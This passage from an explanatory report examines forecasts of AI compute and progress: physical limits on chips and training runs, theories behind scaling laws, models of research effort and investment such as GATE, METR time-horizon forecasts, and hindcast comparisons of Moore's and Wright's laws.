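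The model extends the trends in both inputs until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a size drawn from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres and a minimum of about 0.7, close to the size of a silicon atom. Designers can then add cores only by using fewer transistors in each, down to a typical minimum of 1.3 million. The H100 has 4.7 million per core, so reaching that minimum with the same number of transistors would make it about three times faster. For the fastest GPUs, the median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033. Speed then levels off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

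Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card passed the bottom of that range in 2025, with a specified speed of about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range is still about ten times higher. This limit on general-purpose cores matters less for AI, because designers got around it by building specialised cores. The H100's tensor cores, for example, already reach 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

The dates are also uncertain because process size is now only the name of a manufacturing generation, and the sizes named on imec's roadmap are well below the model's physical limit. The model leaves out stacked transistors. Its strongest claim is that ordinary shrinking will run out; how quickly GPUs will level off is much less certain.

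### How efficient can a chip become?

Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that a conventional chip could use for one 4-bit operation. Erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and switching reliably takes at least ten times more. The chip also has to charge the wires between transistors. The total is

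E = NQ + NcℓV²

where N is the number of transistors that switch, with about one wire charged for each. Q is the energy per switch, c the capacitance of a metre of wire, ℓ the length of each wire and V the voltage.

| Input | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Transistors switched per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Wire capacitance, c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
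| Wire length, ℓ | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Voltage has an especially large effect because the formula squares it, so going from 0.6 volts to 0.1 cuts the wiring energy 36-fold. The leakage that ended Dennard scaling is again the obstacle to lowering voltage, and Ho and colleagues cite an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

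Sampling from all the ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. On that assumption, efficiency could improve 207-fold over the H100, with a standard deviation of about fivefold either way. If efficiency grows by 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100, around 2038. If it doubles every 2.7 years, they would reach it around 2043.

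According to Nvidia's specifications, its 2025 Blackwell Ultra chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second on 1,400 watts, or 1.1 × 10¹³ per joule. The ceiling is about 440 times higher. By this measure, the newer chip is further below its ceiling than the H100 was, because real chips gain less efficiency from shorter number formats than the square rule implies.

The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If efficiency improved 207-fold and the chips cost nothing, the same computing would still need about $14 of electricity, so the total cost could fall at most about 2,300-fold unless electricity became cheaper. At the recent 49% annual growth in price-performance, a fall that large would take about 19 years, so this limit has little effect on a ten-year forecast.

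Earlier estimates of the efficiency limit give reason for caution. A 2005 paper put the maximum for the technology of its day at about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP/s per watt, and the Frontier supercomputer later achieved five times that. As Ho and colleagues point out, the 2005 estimate had no error range, so it is hard to say whether it failed. Their own estimate has one, but it covers only digital silicon chips that discard the energy of each switch as heat. The model excludes optical connections, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which would recover some of that energy.

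### How large can a training run be?

A neural network learns in steps, each of which processes a batch of text and adjusts the parameters before the next batch begins. Within a step, each layer can start only after the one before it finishes. More chips can share the work inside a layer, but the layers still have to run in order.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, turned this into a limit on compute. Suppose a model has N parameters and L layers, and trains on 20N tokens in batches of b tokens. It needs 20N/b steps. Each step passes through every layer forwards and backwards, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way, so it takes at least 4Lt, where t is the minimum delay for one multiplication and the communication that goes with it. The whole run takes at least

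80NLt/b

With 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens, a delay of 9 microseconds and three months of training, a model can have at most 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. The largest possible run is therefore about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, however many chips the developer buys.

Chips begin to sit idle well before that point, because splitting a run among more chips makes each one exchange more data relative to the arithmetic it does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated many ways of dividing the work to find the size at which chips fall below 80% of the utilisation that a single chip can sustain.

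| Three-month run on H100s | Compute at which utilisation drops |
|---|---|
| Standard servers and network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Every chip linked as fast as those inside one server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Standard hardware, batch size growing faster | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

For the older A100, the figure is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly higher than for the H100. An H100 server does about three times as much arithmetic as an A100 server but has only twice the network bandwidth, so it reaches the bottleneck sooner.

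If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, they will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2028 and the absolute limit in late 2033. Both dates could easily be wrong by years. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their formulas accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100. The limits also grow with the square of b/L, so doubling the batch size quadruples them. The latency limit grows with the square of the training time as well, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one.

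Batch size is the most important unknown. Larger batches give a more accurate adjustment at each step, but beyond a critical size the extra text hardly helps. The baseline assumes this critical size grows with the one-sixth power of compute. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek measured a power of about one-third, and this change alone accounts for the difference between the first and last rows of the table. DeepSeek trained many of its models on more text than is optimal for their size, so the higher power may not apply to other runs.

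Developers may run out of money first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

Some of these limits are firmer than others. The minimum heat from erasing a bit applies to any computer that erases bits, whatever its material. The limits on transistor size and voltage apply to a type of chip that took decades and enormous investment to develop, so a replacement would probably arrive slowly and visibly. The batch-size limit depends on a training method, which a developer could change in software within months. A ten-year forecast can therefore rely much more on the physical limits than on those set by today's algorithms.

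### Why does loss fall as a power law?

The loss equation for language models is a fitted curve, so it doesn't explain why the same exponents should hold for larger models. Several theories try to explain this. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, present an explanation of the data exponent that they credit to a 2021 paper by Marcus Hutter. This explanation treats learning as a matter of encountering rare things.

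Suppose that text contains a long list of features, such as facts or turns of phrase, ranked from common to rare. The chance that a random example contains the feature of rank r is proportional to r^(−ζ). Until the model has learned that feature, it adds an amount proportional to r^(−β) to the loss. A larger ζ means that features become rare more quickly down the list, and a larger β means that they become unimportant more quickly. (This β is not the exponent in the loss equation.)

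After D examples, the model has probably seen every feature whose expected count is at least one. If Z is the constant that makes the chances add up to one, the last such feature has rank

r* = (D/Z)^(1/ζ)

The remaining excess loss is the sum of r^(−β) over all the rarer features. For a long list, this is proportional to (r*)^(−(β − 1)). Putting in r* gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−(β − 1)/ζ)

The data exponent is therefore (β − 1)/ζ. The sharp cutoff at r* is a simplification, but Zhao and Ren show that using the exact chance of missing each feature changes only the constant in front.

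With ζ = 1.5 and β = 1.55, the exponent is 0.37, the same as in Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit. Ten times as much data takes the model 4.6 times further down the list and cuts the data part of the excess loss to 43% of its earlier value.

The derivation needs several assumptions:

- Examples are independent of one another.
- The model learns a feature perfectly the first time it appears.
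- The contributions of different features to the loss simply add up.
- Frequency and importance both follow power laws along the same ranking.
- The list of features never ends.

If every feature takes 50 sightings to learn instead of one, r* is smaller but grows at the same rate, so the exponent stays the same. The exponent does change if rarer features take more sightings than common ones. With a finite list of features, the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential fall. Real text also contains many near-copies, so it has fewer independent examples than documents.

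Zhao and Ren's derivation takes ζ and β as given, so predicting the exponent requires measuring both independently of the loss curve. Fitting the curve gives only one exponent, which cannot determine two unknowns. For example, an exponent of 0.37 fits ζ = 1.1 with β = 1.40 just as well as ζ = 2 with β = 1.73.

The theory would be easier to test if it assumed that a feature's importance is proportional to its frequency. In that case β equals ζ and the data exponent is 1 − 1/ζ, so an exponent of 0.37 requires a ζ of about 1.6. Word frequencies in ordinary text fall with an exponent close to 1, which would put the data exponent near zero. So either the relevant features are not single words or their importance is not proportional to their frequency. Until researchers can identify and count the features that a model learns, the theory is compatible with almost any exponent.

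Zhao and Ren's account of the parameter exponent has a similar gap. They treat the model as dividing the possible inputs into small regions and approximating the right answer in each. The error is then at most proportional to N^(−γs/d), where d is the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary, s measures how smoothly the answer changes, and γ measures how well the model reuses its parameters. Because this is only an upper bound, the loss could fall faster, and we could not work out how much faster even with exact values of d, s and γ.

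The theory still predicts what would change the exponent. If a developer selected training text so that rare features appeared more often, ζ would fall. A fall in ζ from 1.5 to 1.2, with β unchanged, would raise the exponent from 0.37 to 0.46, so halving the data part of the excess loss would take 4.5 times as much data instead of 6.6. A developer could test that prediction by training small models on both kinds of text. Dennard and colleagues made a comparable check in 1974 by building and measuring the smaller transistor before anyone relied on the rule.

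## What do models of research, production and investment predict?

Physics limits how good a chip can become, but how fast chips improve also depends on how much work people put into improving them. Some structural models treat progress as the result of effort, such as engineers trying new designs, companies paying for research, or AI developers buying compute for experiments. Unlike trend extrapolations, these models give forecasts that depend on whether that effort keeps growing.

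### Random search for cheaper designs

*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) explains Wright's law as the result of random search. A manufacturer tries designs at random from a fixed population of possibilities and keeps a new one only if it is cheaper. In a simple case, the possible costs are spread evenly between zero and a starting cost of 1. A random design then improves on a current cost of c with probability c. Each success halves the cost on average, so the next success takes about twice as many attempts. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) shows that the average cost after t attempts in this case is 1/(1 + t), a power law. The cost falls to a tenth after 9 attempts and to a hundredth after 99.

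Real products have many parts, and changing one often affects others. McNerney and colleagues model a product as n components, each of which affects d components, counting itself. In each attempt, a manufacturer picks one component at random, draws new costs for all d components that it affects, and keeps the changes only if their combined cost is lower. For a single component, the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, so a higher γ means that cheap versions are rarer. To beat the current total, all d new costs must be low at the same time, and the chance of that is proportional to c^(γd). In the long run, the cost therefore falls as

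c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

If γd is 1, the cost halves each time the total number of attempts doubles. If γd is 3, a doubling cuts the cost by only about 20%, a common figure in industry, and halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts. The number of components does not affect the exponent. A product with a thousand components improves slowly at first for longer than one with ten, but eventually improves as fast if each component affects equally few others.

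When some components are more entangled than others, the slowest one to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole product improves. In simulations, a product with one such bottleneck improved in rare, large steps. When four components were equally slow, their steps averaged out and progress was steadier. A smooth cost record may therefore come from a design without a dominant bottleneck.

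It is hard to predict an exponent with the model. Lafond and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.68 for DRAM, which implies that γd is about 1.5. Two linked components with a γ of 0.75 would fit that value equally well as three with a γ of 0.5. Engineers could count the links in a design, but McNerney and colleagues point out that the count depends on whether they describe the product as a few large systems or as many individual parts.

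In these models, attempts, rather than production, reduce the cost, so the models give Wright's law only if manufacturers make a fixed number of attempts per unit produced. If attempts grow exponentially, the cost falls exponentially over time. If a company makes the same number of attempts every year, doubling the total from its first ten years takes another ten years and, with a γd of 3, reduces the cost by only 20%.

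Another weakness of search models is that they assume a fixed population of designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises them for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) includes part of this exchange. In its model, applied researchers search among the available possibilities, while basic research improves those possibilities. If effort in both is constant, technology improves at the same rate as basic knowledge, and the amount of applied research determines only how far technology lags behind that knowledge. The claim that constant effort brings diminishing returns therefore depends on whether basic research keeps improving the possibilities.

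### Research effort and chip density

Chip density grew exponentially for decades, but so did the research effort behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that doubling density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of density divided by the number of researchers. Because density grew at a steady 35% a year in log terms while the number of researchers rose, research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year.

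This does not mean each engineer now achieves less in absolute terms. Doubling the Intel 4004's transistor count would have added 2,300 transistors, while doubling the A100's would add 54 billion. Bloom and colleagues count both as the same amount of progress because they measure ideas by proportional gains. They acknowledge that a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", which is the relevant question for a forecaster.

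Economists often model research with the equation

(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(−φ)E^λ

The left side is the growth rate of the technology level A, here chip density. E is research effort and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the growth rate, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is above zero, each proportional gain is harder than the last. Many growth models set φ to zero and λ to one, so they predict that a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. Bloom and colleagues' data on chips contradict that prediction.

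For growth to stay constant, rising effort has to offset the increasing difficulty exactly. This requires

growth in A = (λ/φ) × growth in E

In the chip data, effort grew by 6.8% a year and density by 35%, so λ/φ is about 5.1. The history gives only this ratio, not λ and φ separately. If effort stops growing when the growth rate is g, the equation gives

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + φgt)^(1/φ)

The table applies this to chip density, starting from a two-year doubling time. The last row instead assumes that research productivity falls by 6.8% every calendar year, whether or not density improves.

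| Assumption, with research effort frozen | Density after 10 years | Density after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity stays constant | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| λ = 0.4, φ = 0.08 | 21-fold | 250-fold |
| λ = 1, φ = 0.20 | 14-fold | 80-fold |
| Research productivity falls with the calendar | 12-fold | 44-fold |

The last three rows fit the same past averages, but their predictions differ by a factor of almost six after 20 years. If difficulty depends on the density already reached, progress with a frozen workforce keeps slowing but never stops, whereas if it depends on the date, total improvement can never exceed about 165-fold. Bloom and colleagues lean towards the view that difficulty depends on density, suggesting that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

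The search model can be written in the same form. If A is one divided by the cost, its growth rate is proportional to A^(−γd), so γd corresponds to φ and λ is 1. With unconnected components and evenly spread costs, φ is also 1, and performance grows only as fast as effort. The 6.8% annual growth in researchers would then have raised density by 6.8% a year instead of 35%. If the search model is right, either each researcher tried far more designs every year or science kept improving the options, and a count of researchers measures neither.

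### GATE: investment, compute and automation

Research budgets also depend on what the technology earns. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy that includes this feedback. Investment buys compute, compute lets AI automate work, and automation raises output, part of which people reinvest. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), describes the chain with linked equations. In simplified form, the main ones are:

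- **Hardware:** dQ/dt = IH − 0.3Q. The stock of computing hardware Q grows with investment I times the compute that each dollar buys, H, and loses 30% a year.
- **Efficiency:** Hardware efficiency H and software efficiency S each follow the research equation above, with research spending as the effort. Both slow down as they approach a ceiling.
- **Effective compute:** C = QS. Better software makes the whole existing stock more useful, while better hardware affects only new purchases.
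- **Automation:** The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective training compute, until it reaches 100%.
- **Output:** People and AI systems perform tasks, which combine with physical capital to produce goods. Tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the total.

Buying hardware quickly costs more than buying it slowly, because chip factories take years to build. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when they run the model. The default assumption is that a hundredfold increase in compute for running the model substitutes for a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit.

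The parameters have very uneven support:

| Parameter | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar of hardware | 10¹⁸ FLOP a year | Measured: price and speed of an H100 |
| Hardware lost each year | 30% | Measured: GPU failures in the Titan supercomputer |
| Hardware research | λ = 0.14, φ = 0.077 | Partly measured: GPU trends and a chess program |
| Software research | λ = 0.14, φ = 0.32 | Partly measured: several kinds of software |
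| Cost exponent for rapid expansion | 4 | Assumed |
| Highest possible software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level | Assumed |
| Effective compute to automate all tasks | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP | Assumed from comparisons with the brain and evolution |

Even the partly measured values rest on large assumptions. The value for λ starts from 0.4, an estimate from work on the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI multiplies this by 0.35 to convert money into researchers and uses the result for both chips and AI software. The paper also states some defaults inconsistently, such as the software ceiling, which is 10,000 in a table and 100,000 in the text.

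GATE's research equations imply that freezing research spending would slow software progress much more than hardware progress. In the model, efficiency initially grows 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. Without the model's ceilings, ten years of growth at these rates would improve hardware 16-fold and software about 1,100-fold. With constant research spending, the improvements would be 12-fold and 39-fold. The difference comes mostly from φ, which is four times larger for software, and from software's faster initial growth, which uses up the easy gains sooner.

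The compute needed for full automation matters even more. GATE allows values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. This range alone would spread the date of full automation over eight years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and over 27 years if it only doubled each year. With the default settings, automation starts to rise at about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP, and each further tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of all tasks. Epoch AI had only weak evidence for this slope.

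Epoch AI reports that, in the model, the economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlights the model's default forecast of 23% growth in world output in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 35 times what six of the largest data-centre operators are on track to spend in 2026.

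The gap arises partly because GATE does not model companies. Instead, an imaginary planner chooses the investment that is best for households over their lifetimes, and in the default version the planner knows how automation will unfold. Real investors face uncertainty, and competitors capture some of the benefit of their research. GATE has optional settings for both, but its investment path is still closer to a recommendation than a forecast, and Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as qualitative. Sarma and colleagues note that the influential models based on compute lack independent validation, and that the field has few resolved forecasts to check them against.

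A user can still learn from GATE by changing one assumption at a time, for example to compare a slowdown in chip research with one in software research. The difference between the two results depends on fewer of the guessed parameters than the predicted date of full automation does. It still depends on treating software progress as a single multiplier, which the GATE paper lists as a limitation.

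### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

That multiplier implies that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

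Removing modern improvements one at a time from a small model showed that most saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvement over an older type of network was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding generous estimates for better data and other untested changes still left the total below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. If the excess loss falls as C^(−a) with the old design and C^(−b) with the new one, the new design's saving in compute is

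f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute that the old design would need. When a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. When b is larger, the saving grows with compute even if nobody invents anything further. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to Transformers. The better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 contributes another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Other improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360. The original estimate was 6.5 times larger, but this total accounts for most of it on a logarithmic scale.

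A measured efficiency trend therefore depends on the algorithm used for comparison. In a series of Transformers with the same design, each trained on more compute than the last, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend separately from compute would wrongly expect it to continue even if training runs stopped growing.

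The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 reaches roughly 100,000 times the compute that a model of that size would normally need. Researchers have also spent far less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain they could explain. Their reconstruction ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

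*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but questions what it implies for a slowdown. The paper contrasts two equations for capability, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Under the second equation, if algorithms are ahead of compute (T), capability equals T². Doubling compute quadruples capability, while better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Someone who measured algorithmic progress as capability divided by compute would get T, and would mistake growth in compute for better algorithms. In this case, a sudden leap in algorithms, even one produced by automated AI research, would have little effect without more compute.

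The paper also suggests that history may look this way because developers knew that training runs were growing, so they looked for algorithms that worked well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for gains at a fixed scale instead. In that case, Gundlach and colleagues would be right about where past progress came from, but algorithms could keep improving after a slowdown.

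Scale dependence matters more for some forecasts than for others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models whether developers with small budgets can catch up with the leaders, uses a single growth rate for algorithmic progress and argues that allowing for scale dependence would not change its results. It gives more weight to the possibility that leading companies will keep their discoveries secret, which would slow everyone else's progress.

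### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compare a trend forecast with a structural one. METR defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially. Extending the time horizon trend does not take compute into account, while Whitfill and colleagues' model makes the time horizon depend on compute in two ways.

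Larger training runs lengthen the time horizon directly, and compute spent on experiments leads to better algorithms. The first relation is

Y ∝ (AC)^ε

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The second is the research equation again, with experimental compute as the effort, so in the long run A grows λ/φ times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, then

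growth in Y = ε(1 + λ/φ) × growth in research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues forecast the time horizon's growth by dividing its past growth by the past growth in OpenAI's compute, then multiplying by the expected future growth in that compute. This method doesn't require separate estimates of ε, λ and φ. To estimate future compute, they use OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, then hold growth at the final year's rate. They also assume that compute per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

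On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumed link between compute and time horizon by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so the comparison isolates the direct effect of training compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a slope ε of about 0.45. After a correction for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within the groups.

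This supports the direct effect but does not test whether better algorithms depend on experimental compute. The table shows what happens if compute growth halves under different assumptions about algorithms. The calculation starts from a seven-month doubling time, which is growth of 1.19 a year in the natural logarithm. Dividing by 0.45 gives 2.6 for effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 1.27 of that, or 3.5-fold growth a year, to algorithms, and training compute supplies the rest.

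| What drives progress | New doubling time | Delay after ten more doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon follows the calendar | 7 months | None |
| Algorithms improve at a fixed yearly rate | 9.4 months | 2.0 years |
| Algorithms depend on compute and staff | 12.7 months | 4.8 years |
| Algorithms depend on compute alone | 14 months | 5.8 years |

The third row uses Whitfill and colleagues' rough estimate that the time horizon's growth would fall by 45% if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. The split between compute and algorithms is also uncertain, because their 95% interval for algorithmic progress is about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

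The model also assumes that AI systems cannot do research well enough to improve algorithms without more experimental compute. If they could, progress could speed up even while compute growth slowed, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast applies only until that happens. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that algorithmic gains may also depend on the size of the training run. If so, a developer that spent more on experiments but stopped enlarging its training runs would gain less than the model implies.

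The slope ε showed signs of falling at higher compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven. Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold increase in the time horizon is easier in some ranges than in others, which is another reason to doubt that the slope is constant.

The forecast slowdown has not occurred, but measurements since 2025 already cast doubt on the fixed ratio between time horizon and compute. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, the time horizon doubled about every 4.6 months, or every 5.2 months if the true figure for Mythos is at the bottom of METR's interval. The largest training runs did not start growing faster over those years, although compute for experiments may have.

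Reasoning models could explain part of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. With a slope of 0.45, such an increase would lengthen the time horizon 2.8-fold, or about one and a half doublings. Over three years, the time horizon gained two to three doublings more than the seven-month trend implied. If the faster pace since GPT-4 better reflects how the time horizon responds to compute, halving compute growth would delay a milestone ten doublings away by 3.8 years instead of 5.8.

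## Can data identify the underlying process, and which method forecasts best?

A falling cost curve looks much the same whether the cause is growing production, research or advances made elsewhere. The cause still matters because the explanations lead to different forecasts once production or research stops growing at its usual rate. Hindcasts can show which formula has predicted best even when nobody knows the cause.

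### Six formulas and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It tested six formulas on yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. Each series covered between 10 and 39 years. In the table, t is the date, q is the year's production, Q is cumulative production, and a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each technology.

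| Formula | Logarithm of unit cost | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | a + bt | Time |
| Wright | a + b log Q | All production so far |
| Lagged Wright | a + b log(Q − q) | Production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | a + b log q | The scale of current production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (SKC) | a + b log q + c log(Q − q) | Scale and past production |
| Nordhaus | a + bt + c log Q | Time and all production so far |

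For each starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted a formula to the earlier data, forecast every later year, and recorded the error in the base-ten logarithm of the cost.

They soon dropped the Nordhaus formula because, although it fitted past data well, its forecasts had large and erratic errors. The formula attributes cost declines to both time and cumulative production, which usually rise almost in step, so very different splits between the two fit equally well. Suppose cumulative production grows at a rate of 0.63 a year, as it did for DRAM. Cost then falls at a rate of 0.45 with either a coefficient of −0.45 on time alone or coefficients of +0.81 on time and −2 on log production, because 0.81 − 2 × 0.63 = −0.45. If production growth slows to 0.53, the first version forecasts a 90-fold improvement over ten years, while the second forecasts only a 12-fold improvement.

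The other five formulas produced 37,745 errors, or about 7,500 each, many of them for overlapping periods. The square root of the error's size grew roughly in a straight line with the forecast horizon h, in years:

√|error| = α + βh

The intercept α was between 0.16 and 0.19 for every formula, and the slope β was between 0.024 and 0.028. With values near the middle of those ranges, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.9 after 20 years.

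Wright's law forecast slightly better than Moore's law, with errors that grew a little more slowly, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula did significantly worse at short horizons, which suggests that past production contains information that current production does not. The SKC formula's errors grew significantly faster than those of Wright's law, probably because SKC's extra variable led to overfitting.

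The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Combining the lowest α and the lowest β found for any formula gives a typical ten-year error of 1.4-fold, and combining the highest gives 1.7-fold. The same calculation across technologies gives a range from 1.05-fold to 3.6-fold. Both ranges are somewhat exaggerated, since the extreme values of α and β may come from different formulas or technologies, but the difference between the ranges is still large. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Someone forecasting memory prices would learn more from how volatile those prices have been than from choosing between Moore's law and Wright's law.

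Lafond and colleagues ran their own hindcasts of Wright's law and the time trend, starting each forecast from the latest cost instead of a fitted line. When one was too optimistic, the other usually was too, by a similar amount. Wright's law had a small advantage, but it depended on knowing future production. If DRAM production follows a random walk, uncertainty about future production would widen the ten-year forecast range from Wright's law by up to about a tenth. The law's advantage for DRAM is much smaller, since it leaves only 1% less of the yearly variation in cost unexplained than the time trend does.

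### Why several explanations fit the same data

Economists say data identify a cause when they would have looked different without it. Cost records seldom identify a cause in this sense. When production and research both grow exponentially, their logarithms rise in a straight line with time, so production, research and time all fit the cost data equally well.

How little a smooth record reveals can be estimated for DRAM. Suppose the logarithm of its cost changes each year by

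−a − b × (growth in cumulative production) + noise

where a is progress that would happen anyway and b is the effect of production. If the forecaster assumes that a is zero, 36 yearly changes determine b quite precisely, at 0.68 with a standard error of about 0.10. But that assumption gives production all the credit in advance. If a can take any value, only the ups and downs in production growth contain information about b. Their standard deviation is 0.133, and that of the noise is 0.38, so the standard error of b is about

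0.38 / (0.133 × √36) = 0.48

If the estimate stayed at 0.68, its 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.6, which is consistent with production having no effect and with it explaining the whole decline. Cutting the standard error to 0.34, half the estimate, would take about 70 years of similar data, or 18 years if the swings in production growth were twice as large.

Lafond and colleagues' data on other hardware do not settle the question either. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost that each law does not explain.

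| Technology | Volatility of cumulative production | Unexplained by a time trend | Unexplained by Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DRAM | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Laser diodes | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Laser diodes had by far the most irregular production, so they should provide the best test. Time is a slightly better predictor for them, but the series is only 12 years long.

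Production and cost could be strongly related because falling costs raise production, rather than the reverse. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) illustrates this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose that outside advances lower a product's cost at a rate of 0.45 a year and that production has no effect on cost. Each 1% fall in price raises demand by 1%, and demand would also grow at a rate of 0.18 a year if prices stayed the same. Production then grows at 0.63 a year. A forecaster who fits Wright's law to these data will find an exponent of 0.45 ÷ 0.63, or 0.71. DRAM's actual trends imply the same exponent, but in this example subsidizing production would not lower the cost.

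Models of research and of design search have the same difficulty, since past trends determine only combinations of their parameters.

### What would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence comes from periods when a possible cause changes abruptly for an unrelated reason. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Orders depended much more on military needs than on the price of weapons, so falling costs were not the main reason for rising production. Production also rose steeply and then fell, which made it possible to distinguish its effect on costs from the effect of time passing.

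One example is an armoured car made by Ford. Monthly production peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. If cost depended on the current scale of production, as in Goddard's formula, the cars should have become more expensive to make.

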